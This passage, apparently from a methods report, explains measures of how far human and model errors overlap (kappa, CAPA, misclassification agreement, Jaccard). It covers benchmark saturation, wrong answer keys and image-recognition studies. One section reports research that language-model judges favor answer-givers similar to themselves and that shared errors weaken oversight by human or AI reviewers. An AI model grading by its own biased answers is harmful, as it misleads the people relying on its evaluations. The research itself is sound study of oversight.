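Brain-Score divides each network's κ by the average κ between people, called the human–human ceiling. A network scores 1 if its mistakes overlap with people's as much as people's mistakes overlap with one another's.

The comparison is fair only if the researcher scores the model against the same kind of human reference as the ceiling uses. In the earlier example, people fail on 10% of 800 easy items and 60% of 200 hard ones, and the model fails on 5% and 30%. The majority vote of a large panel would be right on every easy item and wrong on every hard one.

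| Human reference | Expected κ for another person | Expected κ for the model |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average score of a panel on each item | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Majority vote of a large panel | 0.50 | 0.31 |

A majority vote removes the random part of human errors. A researcher who scored the model against that vote but used pairs of people for the ceiling would get a κ of 0.31 for the model and a ceiling of 0.25, and might wrongly conclude that the model is more humanlike than people are. The vote can also remove the errors altogether. If people failed on 40% of the hard items instead of 60%, a large panel's majority would always be right, and κ would be zero for every model.

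In the silhouette data that Athreya and Malladi used, averaging made almost no difference. The mean κ was 0.487 between one person and the average of the other nine, and 0.489 between pairs of people. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ of any model, at 0.59. This was above the ceiling of 0.489 for an average pair, although the model's interval included that ceiling, and below the 0.616 for the person most consistent with the rest of the panel. The bootstrap resampled the 80 images but kept the ten people fixed, so it doesn't show how much the results would change with another ten people.

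A low ceiling may also hide a real difference between people and a model. One way to check is to compare them only on items where people agree. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) does this for four image models, using raw agreement on a two-way choice. Even for images that all participants classified the same way, average agreement with the models was 45.3% to 54.5%, about chance level. On trials where participants said they were certain, agreement was 48.0% to 52.6%, while the lower bound of the human ceiling was at least 92.6%, a gap too large for disagreement among people to explain.

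### When the model makes too few errors

Current language models often make too few errors on standard tests for anyone to measure overlap. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 96.0%, and Artificial Analysis independently measured 96.3% and 96.1% at two settings, which leaves about eight errors. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the test "clearly saturated," and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page.

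The *GPQA* page of Inspect Evals, a test collection from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists human expert accuracy as 69.7%. An expert at that level would get 60 of the 198 questions wrong and would share two or three of the model's eight errors by chance. κ could then range only from −0.08 (no shared errors) to 0.18 (all eight shared), rising by 0.03 with each shared error.

The conditional miss rate is no easier to estimate precisely. If the expert also fails on four of the eight questions the model got wrong, the rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 84%. Even if the expert gets all eight right, the interval extends up to 37%. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either side of 50% takes nearly 100 model errors, or about 2,400 questions for a model that is right 96% of the time.

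Using harder items to solve this problem changes the population that the result describes. In the example with easy and hard items, κ is 0.15 on the full set, and the person fails on 40% of the items the model gets wrong. On the hard items alone, κ is zero because the failures are independent, but the person fails on 60% of the items the model gets wrong. Both results are correct, but a company whose reviewers see the full mix needs the 40% figure.

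The company can still oversample hard items if it knows how common they are in practice. With 500 easy and 500 hard items, the model would make 175 errors instead of 100, which gives a more precise estimate. To recover the 40%, the company weights the easy items as 80% of the total and the hard ones as 20%.

Choosing items by how people performed on them also distorts the result. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that the 198 GPQA questions were selected from a pool of 448 by keeping those that expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This removed nearly all of the experts' errors and inflated the non-experts' error rate, so measuring overlap requires answers from other people. Fresh answers are also needed for items chosen because a model failed on them once, since some of those failures were due to chance.

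### Wrong reference answers

Harder tests also tend to have less reliable answer keys, because fewer people can check them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. *Every Benchmark is Broken*, by jonathanpgabor, reports the research organization FutureHouse's finding that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists, are likely wrong.

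If the answer key for an item is wrong and both the person and the model answer correctly, the item is counted as a shared error. If this happens on 1% of 1,000 items, it adds ten errors to the person's total, the model's total and the number they share, which raises the apparent shared error rate by one percentage point.

How much this matters depends on how many real errors there are. The table shows two pairs whose real errors are independent.

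| Accuracy of the two parties | Apparent κ with 1% wrong keys | Apparent share of the model's errors that the person also gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model 90%, person 80% | 0.05 instead of 0 | 27% instead of 20% |
| Both 98% | 0.33 instead of 0 | 35% instead of 2% |

For the second pair, nearly all of the apparent overlap comes from the answer key.

Errors in the answer key can also hide shared mistakes. If whoever wrote the key has the same misconception as the person and the model, all three give the same wrong answer, and the item is scored as correct for both. A model that saw the key in training may also reproduce its errors. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found a model that matched the key on 78% of the items they had identified as mislabeled, while similar models matched it on 38%. They could not tell whether the model had learned from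 the test data or had been tuned too closely to the benchmark.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and grading faults. An ambiguous question has several defensible answers, but the key lists only one. A grading fault may occur when, for example, an automatic grader accepts "4" but rejects "4.00." Ambiguous questions can inflate the overlap in mistakes just as wrong keys do. Grading faults that affect only the model may hide the overlap, because an item that both the person and the model got right then counts as a disagreement.

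Checking every answer key takes a lot of work, so researchers often start with the items that most models get "wrong." *Beyond Accuracy: A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions.

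Land and Bikel use a more elaborate version of this idea. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items and estimated each model's ability. For each item, they then compared whether the results fit better if stronger models are more likely to match the answer key or less likely to. An item is suspect if "less likely" fits better. GPT-5.4, rather than a human expert, made the final judgment that 95% of the 200 most suspect items were mislabeled. They left GPQA Diamond out of this check because judging its questions takes specialist knowledge.

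Deleting all the suspect items would be a mistake in a study of error overlap. Strong models consistently get some items wrong because the answer key is wrong, and others because the models share a false belief, which people may share too. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) flagged questions on which all seven runs chose the same answer but the key gave a different one, and warns that such agreement is a reason to review the key but not evidence that it is wrong. Of three GPQA Diamond questions checked by hand, one had independent evidence that the key was wrong, one was ambiguous and one had a repeated answer option. If a model with eight errors failed on all three, flawed questions would account for more than a third of its errors.

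Removing the 140 questions flagged in that study widened the average accuracy gap between its two methods only from 4.1 to 4.4 percentage points. Overlap is more sensitive to wrong keys, because a key that marks both parties' correct answers as wrong leaves the gap unchanged but adds a shared error. It is safer to have an expert judge each suspect item without seeing who gave which answer. The expert should also check a random sample of the other items, since a search based on disagreement with the key misses items where the answers and the key have the same error.

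### Repeated runs and changed prompts

A language model may give different answers when asked the same question again. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), GPT-4o, an older model, answered two-option questions about made-up words three times each. It gave the same answer all three times on 32% of the items in one experiment and 36% in the other, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Models accessed over the internet varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from their output.

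That study took the majority of each model's three answers and compared it with each participant's answer. Voting reduces noise, but it changes the system being studied. If the model in the example with easy and hard items fails independently on each run, a majority vote of three reduces its errors from 100 to about 49. κ stays at about 0.15, but the person now fails on 54% of the items the model gets wrong instead of 40%, because a larger share of the remaining errors are on hard items. If users will see a single answer, the researcher should calculate the measures for each run separately and average them.

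Running each item more times doesn't replace adding more items. Inspect Evals runs each GPQA Diamond question four times by default, which gives 792 answers to only 198 questions. The bootstrap should therefore resample questions and keep the four answers to each one together.

Technical settings, such as a limit on response length, can severely distort the result. *The Metanym Game* (2026) reports a GPQA Diamond run that limited each response to 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82 of 198 questions right (41%), because 103 of its responses contained no readable answer and counted as wrong. Vals AI lists the preview version of the same model at 95.45%. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens and requesting the unreadable responses again reduced their number to 13.

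Scoring cut-off responses as errors can push κ in either direction. If the model writes longest on questions that people also find hard, these false errors will coincide with human ones and raise κ. If they fall on questions at random, they will lower it. Athreya and Malladi excluded unreadable answers instead of counting them as errors, which avoids false errors but leaves fewer items. They also used one fixed prompt per task and ran the commercial models only once, so their intervals don't cover variation between prompts or runs. A researcher can measure the variation between prompts by repeating the test with several reasonable wordings and reporting κ for each.

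## Measures of whether the wrong answers are the same

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers Sydney, a person who answers Melbourne counts as agreeing with the model as much as one who answers Sydney. Two parties who fail on the same half of the items get a κ of 1 even if they never give the same wrong answer.

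Whether the wrong answers are the same matters when the person is checking the model. If the model wrongly answers Sydney, a reviewer who would have given the same answer sees no reason to question it. A reviewer who would have answered Melbourne may notice the disagreement and look up the answer, or may just replace one wrong answer with another.

In the running example, the model gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and the person also gets 80 of those 100 wrong. If the person's wrong answer matches the model's on all 80, comparing their unaided answers reveals only the model's other 20 errors. If it matches on only 60, the comparison reveals 40 of the model's errors. κ is 0.46 in both cases because it depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong.

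### How often the wrong answers match

The simplest measure is the identical-wrong-answer rate, which is the share of items missed by both parties on which they give the same wrong answer. If both miss the same 80 items and give the same wrong answer on 60 of them, the rate is 75%. If both picked at random among the wrong options, they would match 1/(k − 1) of the time on questions with k options, or a third of the time with four options.

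In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated this rate for every pair of models on two public leaderboards. The average was 60% on the first, where 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. On the second, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with the 13% expected if models picked wrong answers at random. A very high rate can also point to an undisclosed link between two models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

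More recent tests also find many matching errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports that those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, had three models label the kind of solidarity expressed in passages from speeches. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong label 45% to 49% of the time.

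A high rate is not alarming if there are few shared errors. Two parties who share four errors and match on all four have a rate of 100%. For a person checking a model, it is more useful to multiply the rate by the conditional miss rate for unaided answers:

P(person gives the model's wrong answer, given that the model is wrong) = conditional miss rate × identical-wrong-answer rate

In the example, this is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so the person would have given the same wrong answer on 60% of the model's errors.

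### Misclassification agreement

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) proposes misclassification agreement, which is Cohen's kappa between the two parties' answers, calculated only on the items both get wrong. It corrects for how often each party uses each answer. It suits tasks with a fixed set of categories, such as naming the animal in a photo.

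Suppose the 80 jointly missed items are photos of dogs, foxes and wolves, and the wrong answers are as follows:

| | Person says dog | Person says fox | Person says wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says dog | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Model says fox | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Model says wolf | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The answers match on 32 + 12 + 12 = 56 photos, or 70%. Both parties say "dog" half the time and each of the other two answers a quarter of the time, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. Misclassification agreement is (0.70 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.52.

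The estimate is less precise than one based on all 1,000 items would be, because it uses only the 80 shared errors. Its 95% interval is about 0.36 to 0.68. With 20 shared errors in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.20 to 0.84.

The chance correction also underestimates chance agreement when there are few categories. It treats every category as a possible answer to every item, but the correct category is ruled out when both parties are wrong. Suppose the categories are three equally common animals, and both parties misclassify a photo of a dog. If they guess independently between the other two animals, they match half the time, but the formula sets chance agreement at a third. Misclassification agreement is then 0.25 for pure guessing. With C equally common categories, it is 1/(C − 1)², which is negligible for 16 categories. With two categories, the measure is useless because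 both parties can only be wrong in the same way. Calculating chance agreement separately for each true category avoids the problem.

Misclassification agreement complements κ but doesn't replace it. On distorted images, Xu and colleagues found some pairs with high κ and low misclassification agreement, mostly where both parties were often wrong. They found other pairs with low κ and high misclassification agreement, mostly where accuracy was high. They advise caution in interpreting either measure alone.

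### Comparing errors on different items

Xu and colleagues propose class-level error similarity for cases where the person and the model never answered the same items, or where only summary tables of their answers survive. It requires only a confusion matrix for each of them, which is a table of how often they gave each answer to items of each true category.

For each true category, the measure uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how the two parties' errors are distributed among the wrong answers. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Xu and colleagues add 0.5 to every count to avoid zeros, multiply each category's divergence by the number of errors in that category, and sum the results. The similarity is 1 / (1 + the sum).

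Suppose a person mistakes 30 dogs for foxes and 10 for wolves, and a model shown different photos mistakes 10 dogs for foxes and 30 for wolves. The divergence is 0.18. Multiplying it by the 80 errors gives about 14, so the similarity is about 0.07. With ten times as many errors in the same proportions, the similarity would drop to 0.007. Because the weights are counts, only values from tests of the same size are comparable. Weighting each category by its share of the errors would remove the effect of test size.

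Comparing errors by category can show differences that overall accuracy hides. Kostikova and colleagues compared the confusion matrices of trained student annotators and models by eye. The annotators labeled 18% of the passages expressing "group-based" solidarity (based on belonging to the same community) as "compassionate" (based on need), while the models did this for only 5% to 6%. The models more often made the opposite error. For example, gpt-oss-120B labeled 32% of the compassionate passages as group-based.

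Similar confusion matrices don't mean that two parties fail on the same items. A person and a model could each mistake 40 of 1,000 dogs for foxes and have no errors in common. The person would then be an excellent check on the model, even though both make the same kind of error equally often.

### Jaccard overlap of error sets

Studies of language models often report Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items both parties get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. Like κ, it ignores which wrong answer each party gives. In the running example, the overlap is 80 / (100 + 200 − 80) = 0.36.

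Jaccard overlap has no built-in correction for chance. With error rates e1 and e2, independent errors would give

e1·e2 / (e1 + e2 − e1·e2)

The overlap expected by chance is 0.07 for the running example, but it would be 0.33 if the person and the model were each wrong half the time. An overlap of 0.36 is therefore well above chance in the first case but barely above it in the second. Unequal error rates also limit the maximum overlap. The model made 100 errors and the person made 200, so the overlap would be only 0.5 even if the person got every item wrong that the model did.

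Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, report both the overlap between models' errors and the overlap expected if those errors were independent. When chat-style language models labeled politicians' tweets as civil or uncivil, the average overlap between two models was 0.52, compared with an expected value of about 0.13. On a second dataset it was 0.63, compared with 0.12. The errors of RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that they had trained on labeled examples of the task, overlapped much less with those of the other models (0.24 and 0.27). All five chat-style models failed on 298 of the tweets. RoBERTa labeled 182 of those correctly, but a majority vote would have discarded its answers.

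Kostikova and colleagues found overlaps of 0.57 to 0.64 between their models. This seems higher than the overlap in the tweets, possibly in part because the task was harder, and a higher error rate raises the overlap expected by chance.

A stricter version counts an error as shared only when both wrong answers are the same. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), each model answered every question five times, so any two models have 25 pairings of answers per question. The measure divides the number of pairings with the same wrong answer by the number with at least one wrong answer. In the running example, with one answer each per question and the same wrong answer on 60 questions, the measure is 60 / 220 = 0.27.

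### CAPA

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which addresses two limitations of error consistency. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, not just its top choice.

For one question, let p1(o) and p2(o) be the probabilities that the two models assign to option o. If each model picked an answer at random according to its probabilities, the chance that the two picks match would be the sum of p1(o)·p2(o) over the options. The observed agreement is the average of this sum over all questions.

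The chance agreement depends on how much probability each model puts on the correct option. Let m1 and m2 be these probabilities, averaged over all questions. For questions with k options,

chance agreement = m1·m2 + (1 − m1)(1 − m2) / (k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option, assuming each spreads its errors evenly over the k − 1 wrong options. If k varies, the formula uses the average of 1/(k − 1). CAPA is the formula for κ with these values for observed and expected agreement in place of c_obs and c_exp.

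If only the chosen answers are known, the chosen option gets probability 1 and the others 0. This is also the simplest way to include people, who normally give one answer. With two options and only chosen answers, CAPA equals error consistency, because two respondents who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

In the running example with four options, both parties are right on 780 of the 1,000 items, and chance agreement is 0.72 + 0.02/3 = 0.727. CAPA then depends on how many of the 80 shared errors match:

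| Matching wrong answers | Observed agreement | CAPA | Share of the model's errors on which the person gives the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 60 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 80 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 80% |

CAPA is positive even when the wrong answers never match, because the two parties are right together more often than expected by chance. Its single value therefore combines similarity in which items they miss with similarity in which wrong answers they give, and a reader cannot separate the two.

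Using probabilities changes the result when models are unsure. Goel and colleagues give the example of a question with two options, to which one model assigns 49% and 51% and another assigns 51% and 49%. The models' top choices differ, but their probabilities are nearly identical. CAPA's observed agreement on this question is 0.50 for these two models, and would be 0.51 if one model were 99% sure of an option and the other were 51% sure of the same option.

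Computing CAPA from probabilities can also make identical models look unrelated. Suppose two copies of a model assign 80% to the correct option on every question and divide the rest evenly among the wrong ones. Observed agreement then equals chance agreement, so CAPA is 0. κ has the same weakness for two people who are equally likely to fail on every item. A comparison therefore shouldn't mix CAPA values based on probabilities with those based on chosen answers.

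### When one wrong option attracts almost everyone

CAPA's chance agreement assumes that errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Goel and colleagues chose this assumption because options in a multiple-choice test have no fixed meaning. Option B is a different answer in every question, so the frequency of B is little help in predicting which wrong answer to expect. But the wrong options in a question are rarely equally tempting, and test writers often include one that matches a common misconception.

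Suppose one wrong option in each four-option question draws 80% of the wrong answers, and the other two draw 10% each. Two parties who are both wrong then match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, about twice the third that CAPA assumes. CAPA is positive even if the two parties' errors are otherwise completely independent:

| Accuracy of the two parties | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
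| 90% and 80% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Both 50% | 0 | 0.12 |
| Both 30% | 0 | 0.21 |

The matches in this example are real, and a reviewer who chooses the popular wrong option will miss the model's error. But the matches don't show that the two parties are more alike than any other pair would be, or that they learned from the same material. A tempting option can make wrong answers match, just as item difficulty can raise κ.

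To tell whether two parties are especially alike in their errors, a researcher needs a baseline for each question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* calculates it from the wrong answers of all the other models, as the rate at which two of them match on that question. In the example above, the baseline would be 0.66 instead of one third, and the excess would disappear. For someone responsible for a review process, the uncorrected share of matching errors is more useful, because the correction removes the effect of questions that lead both the reviewer and the model to the same wrong answer.

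A preference for certain answer letters can also produce matches. A model that picks A whenever it is unsure will often match a person who does the same, whatever the options say. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which could point to a shared gap in knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from letter preference and depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. Researchers can largely prevent this problem by giving the person and the model the options in different random orders and comparing the content of their answers.

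### What model comparisons have found

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language models that grade other models favor those similar to themselves. Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to more similar models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation could reflect accuracy, since more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble the judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

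A likely reason is that a judge without an answer key relies on its own answers. Kim and colleagues show the effect by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. A wrong answer counts as correct whenever the judge makes the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge had missed. A human reviewer who compares a model's answers with their own would misjudge it in the same way.

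More accurate models also made more similar errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, on MMLU-Pro and on a second test. Kim and colleagues likewise found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. The size of this effect varied a lot between leaderboards. On the 71-model leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy raised the identical-wrong-answer rate by about 5 percentage points, while sharing a developer raised it by 2. On the 349-model leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy raised the rate by about 1 point, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7.

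Tempting wrong options may explain part of this trend. A weak model that doesn't understand a question may guess, which spreads its errors over all the wrong options, while a better model understands enough to choose the tempting one. CAPA would then rise with accuracy even if the models had nothing else in common. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major factor, but a question can be hard without having one tempting wrong answer.

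Later evidence is stronger for the claim that models share wrong answers than for the claim that the best models share the most. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT and Claude models at three sizes on GPQA Diamond. At the two smaller sizes, but not the largest, their wrong answers matched more often than in a baseline that preserved how often each answer occurred. Ding calls this check exploratory. The paper also shows that a single model can consistently repeat the same wrong answer. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 attempts at a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, so asking that model again would have revealed few of these errors.

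These results on judges and rising similarity compare models with one another, not with people. Models could become more alike by converging on mistakes that people also make, or on mistakes that any attentive person would notice. Human reviewers would tend to miss the first kind and catch the second, and telling the two cases apart requires comparing the models' answers with people's.

### Free-text answers and the choice of measure

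Whether wrong answers match is harder to measure for free-text answers than for multiple choice. For free text, Goel and colleagues recommend counting how often the two answers are identical and setting chance agreement to the product of the two accuracies, because two independent parties would almost never produce the same wrong text. With 60 matching errors, the chance-corrected agreement in the running example is (0.84 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.43.

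That reasoning fails for questions with a popular wrong answer. Many people asked for the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" even without a list of options. Comparing the literal text also misses matches, since "March 16" and "16 March" are the same answer. Someone therefore has to group the answers by meaning first, preferably without knowing who gave them. Longer texts should be grouped by specific error. For example, if one summary of a patient's record gives the wrong dose and another omits an allergy, their errors don't match.

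Numerical ratings need a different approach because there may be no single wrong answer to match. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. The correlation between two models' differences from the human ratings shows whether they overrate and underrate the same candidates.

| Question | Measure | Data needed |
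|---|---|---|
| Do both fail on the same items more often than their accuracies imply? | Error consistency (κ) | Right/wrong scores for each item |
| What share of the items that either gets wrong do both get wrong? | Jaccard overlap, with the value for independent errors | Right/wrong scores for each item |
| When both are wrong, how often do they give the same answer? | Identical-wrong-answer rate, ideally with a baseline for each question | Both answers to each item; other respondents' answers for the baseline |
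| On what share of the model's errors would the person have given the same wrong answer? | Matching wrong answers divided by the model's errors | The model's answers and the person's unaided answers |
| Do they confuse the same categories on the same items? | Misclassification agreement | Both answers to each item, with at least three fixed categories |
| Do they make similar kinds of errors, even on different items? | Class-level error similarity | A confusion matrix for each party |
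| Do their answers match more often than their accuracies imply? | CAPA | Chosen options or probabilities, the correct option and the number of options |
| Do their free-text answers match more often than their accuracies imply? | Exact-match version of CAPA | Answers grouped by meaning, and right/wrong scores |
| Do they overrate and underrate the same cases? | Correlation of differences from the reference rating | Numerical ratings and a reference rating for each case |

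## What has been found for people and image models

The first error consistency results, from image recognition, suggested that people and neural networks fail on largely different images. Later studies found more overlap, but the results depend heavily on which images and models the researchers used.

### The 2020 experiment

Geirhos and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment on whether networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. In 1,280 images, the shape came from one object and the texture from another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Another 160 images were line drawings showing only edges, and 160 were black silhouettes. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos.

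On the conflict images, people's errors overlapped much more with one another's than with the networks':

| Pair | κ on the conflict images |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S has feedback connections inspired by the brain, and its developers had presented it as the best available model of the brain's object-recognition pathway. But its errors were much like those of ResNet-50, an ordinary network without feedback, and no closer to people's than those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Other networks with different designs also tended to make mistakes on the same images. The highest κ for any pair was 0.793, between a network with 121 layers and one with 18.

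Together with the accuracies, these values give the share of ResNet-50's errors that people and CORnet-S also got wrong. People failed on about 25% of the images ResNet-50 got wrong, compared with 22.5% of all the conflict images. CORnet-S failed on about 95% of ResNet-50's errors, compared with 82% of all the conflict images. A person would have caught far more of ResNet-50's errors than CORnet-S would, mostly because people were far more accurate.

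That difference in accuracy also limits how high κ could have been. The limits below follow from the average accuracies of the ten people and sixteen standard networks:

| Image set | People's accuracy | Networks' accuracy | Highest possible κ between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture–shape conflict | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Edges | 87% | 23% | 0.08 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 45% | 0.42 |

(The paper's text gives the networks' average on silhouettes as 54%, but the accuracies in its own table average 45%.)

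ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 is more than half the maximum possible given the accuracies. On the edge images, κ had to be close to zero whatever strategy the networks used, so comparing 0.331 with 0.068 exaggerates how much people and networks differ in which images they find hard.

The limits may also help explain why silhouettes were an exception. On conflict and edge images, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet had no higher κ with people. On silhouettes they did, and ImageNet accuracy accounted for about a quarter of the variation in κ. Geirhos and colleagues interpret this as a narrowing gap between human and machine strategies. But the networks that did well on ImageNet also tended to recognize more silhouettes, which brought their accuracy closer to people's and left more room for κ to rise. (On ordinary photos κ fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, but only two people provided data for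 that comparison.)

The accuracies above for the conflict images count only the shape as correct, so a network that answers "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin is marked wrong even though it named the texture correctly. In a further test, κ with people rose from 0.07 for networks that went by shape about 21% of the time to 0.195 for one that did so 81% of the time. The 81% network also gets more answers right under this scoring rule, which raises the limit on κ. The experiment is good evidence that people and these networks relied on different features, but the networks' 18% accuracy already shows much of that.

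### Larger training sets

The next study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), covered far more images and models and produced the model-vs-human benchmark. In a laboratory, 90 people gave 85,120 responses to 17 sets of altered images, including blurred, noisy and low-contrast ones. Human data already existed for 12 of the sets, but different people had seen different images, so nobody could calculate how consistent their errors were.

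Of the benchmark's 52 models, 24 were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The others, including CLIP, differed from these in design, training method or amount of training data.

Larger training sets made models more robust to the distortions. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the accuracy gap between models and people was closing, but a large gap in error consistency remained. In a 2022 post for Machine Learning for Science, the researchers write that none of the most successful models had a design especially similar to the brain's. Training on more data appeared to work much better than imitating how animals learn.

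CLIP ranked first on Brain-Score, which suggested that image–text training also helped, but the gap between people and models remained in a later statistical reanalysis.

### Sorting distortions by human difficulty

An average over all these distortions can hide large differences, since some hardly affect people while others make the object unrecognizable. Their settings are not comparable either, because a blur setting of 10 and a contrast of 10% are on different scales.

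Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put 14 of the image sets on a common scale based on how much each distortion lowers human accuracy. They first converted each accuracy a to log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), and then calculated

difficulty score = (mean log-odds on distorted images − mean log-odds on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

More negative scores mean harder images. Clustering the scores produced four groups, roughly corresponding to undistorted, mildly distorted, severely distorted and unrecognizable images. People did better than chance in 54 of the 65 distorted conditions. Xu and colleagues left the unrecognizable group out of their comparison with models because comparing guesses reveals little. Two people who guess independently have an expected κ of zero, so including these images lowers the human–human ceiling and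 makes the gap between people and models look smaller.

The ranking of 31 models changed with the difficulty of the images. The researchers scored each model by averaging κ and misclassification agreement, then dividing by the corresponding value for pairs of people. On mildly distorted images, convolutional networks ranked above vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. On severely distorted images the order reversed, and κ between people and convolutional networks was close to zero for blur and noise. Image–text models did well on both, but no model came near the level of agreement between people.

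People also agreed less with each other as the images got harder. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortions mainly cause errors on images that were already somewhat ambiguous, so different people get the same ones wrong, while errors under severe distortions depend more on the individual.

The scale equalizes difficulty for people but not for models. If people recognize 50% of the images in some condition and a network only 10%, κ cannot exceed 0.20. The convolutional networks' κ may therefore drop sharply partly because they stopped recognizing the objects, rather than because different images were hard for them than for people.

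It is also unclear how much of the image–text models' advantage comes from the text. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained on the standard ImageNet set, while some of the image–text models were trained on about two billion images. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training. Isolating the effect of captions would require training the same network on the same images, once with captions and once without.

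### LAION-C and newer distortions

Images from the web probably include plenty of blurred and noisy pictures. A model trained on them may therefore do well on such pictures because it was trained on similar ones, not because it can cope with unfamiliar distortions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear online, each with five levels of intensity. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photos, and another covers it with small stickers cut from other photos.

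Nineteen students classified 11,400 of these images into 16 categories. Their average accuracy was 47.0%, and the best student reached about 55%. Of the 58 vision models tested, the best reached 67.5%. The chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both current at the time, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

The averages hide large differences between distortions:

| Distortion | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|
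| Mosaic of other photos | 58% | 54% |
| Shifted strips and colors ("glitched") | 79% | 78% |
| Vertical line segments | 55% | 58% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 63% | 99% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 40% | 81% |
| Stickers | 36% | 53% |

Li and colleagues suspect that models do well on the sticker images partly by using the visible background. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object. A person and a model that use different parts of a picture could complement each other well, but their accuracies alone do not show whether they do.

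κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, according to the caption of the figure that shows it (the main text says 0 to 0.4). Li and colleagues conclude that newer models have become more accurate without becoming more humanlike, since the range is similar to that for older models on other images.

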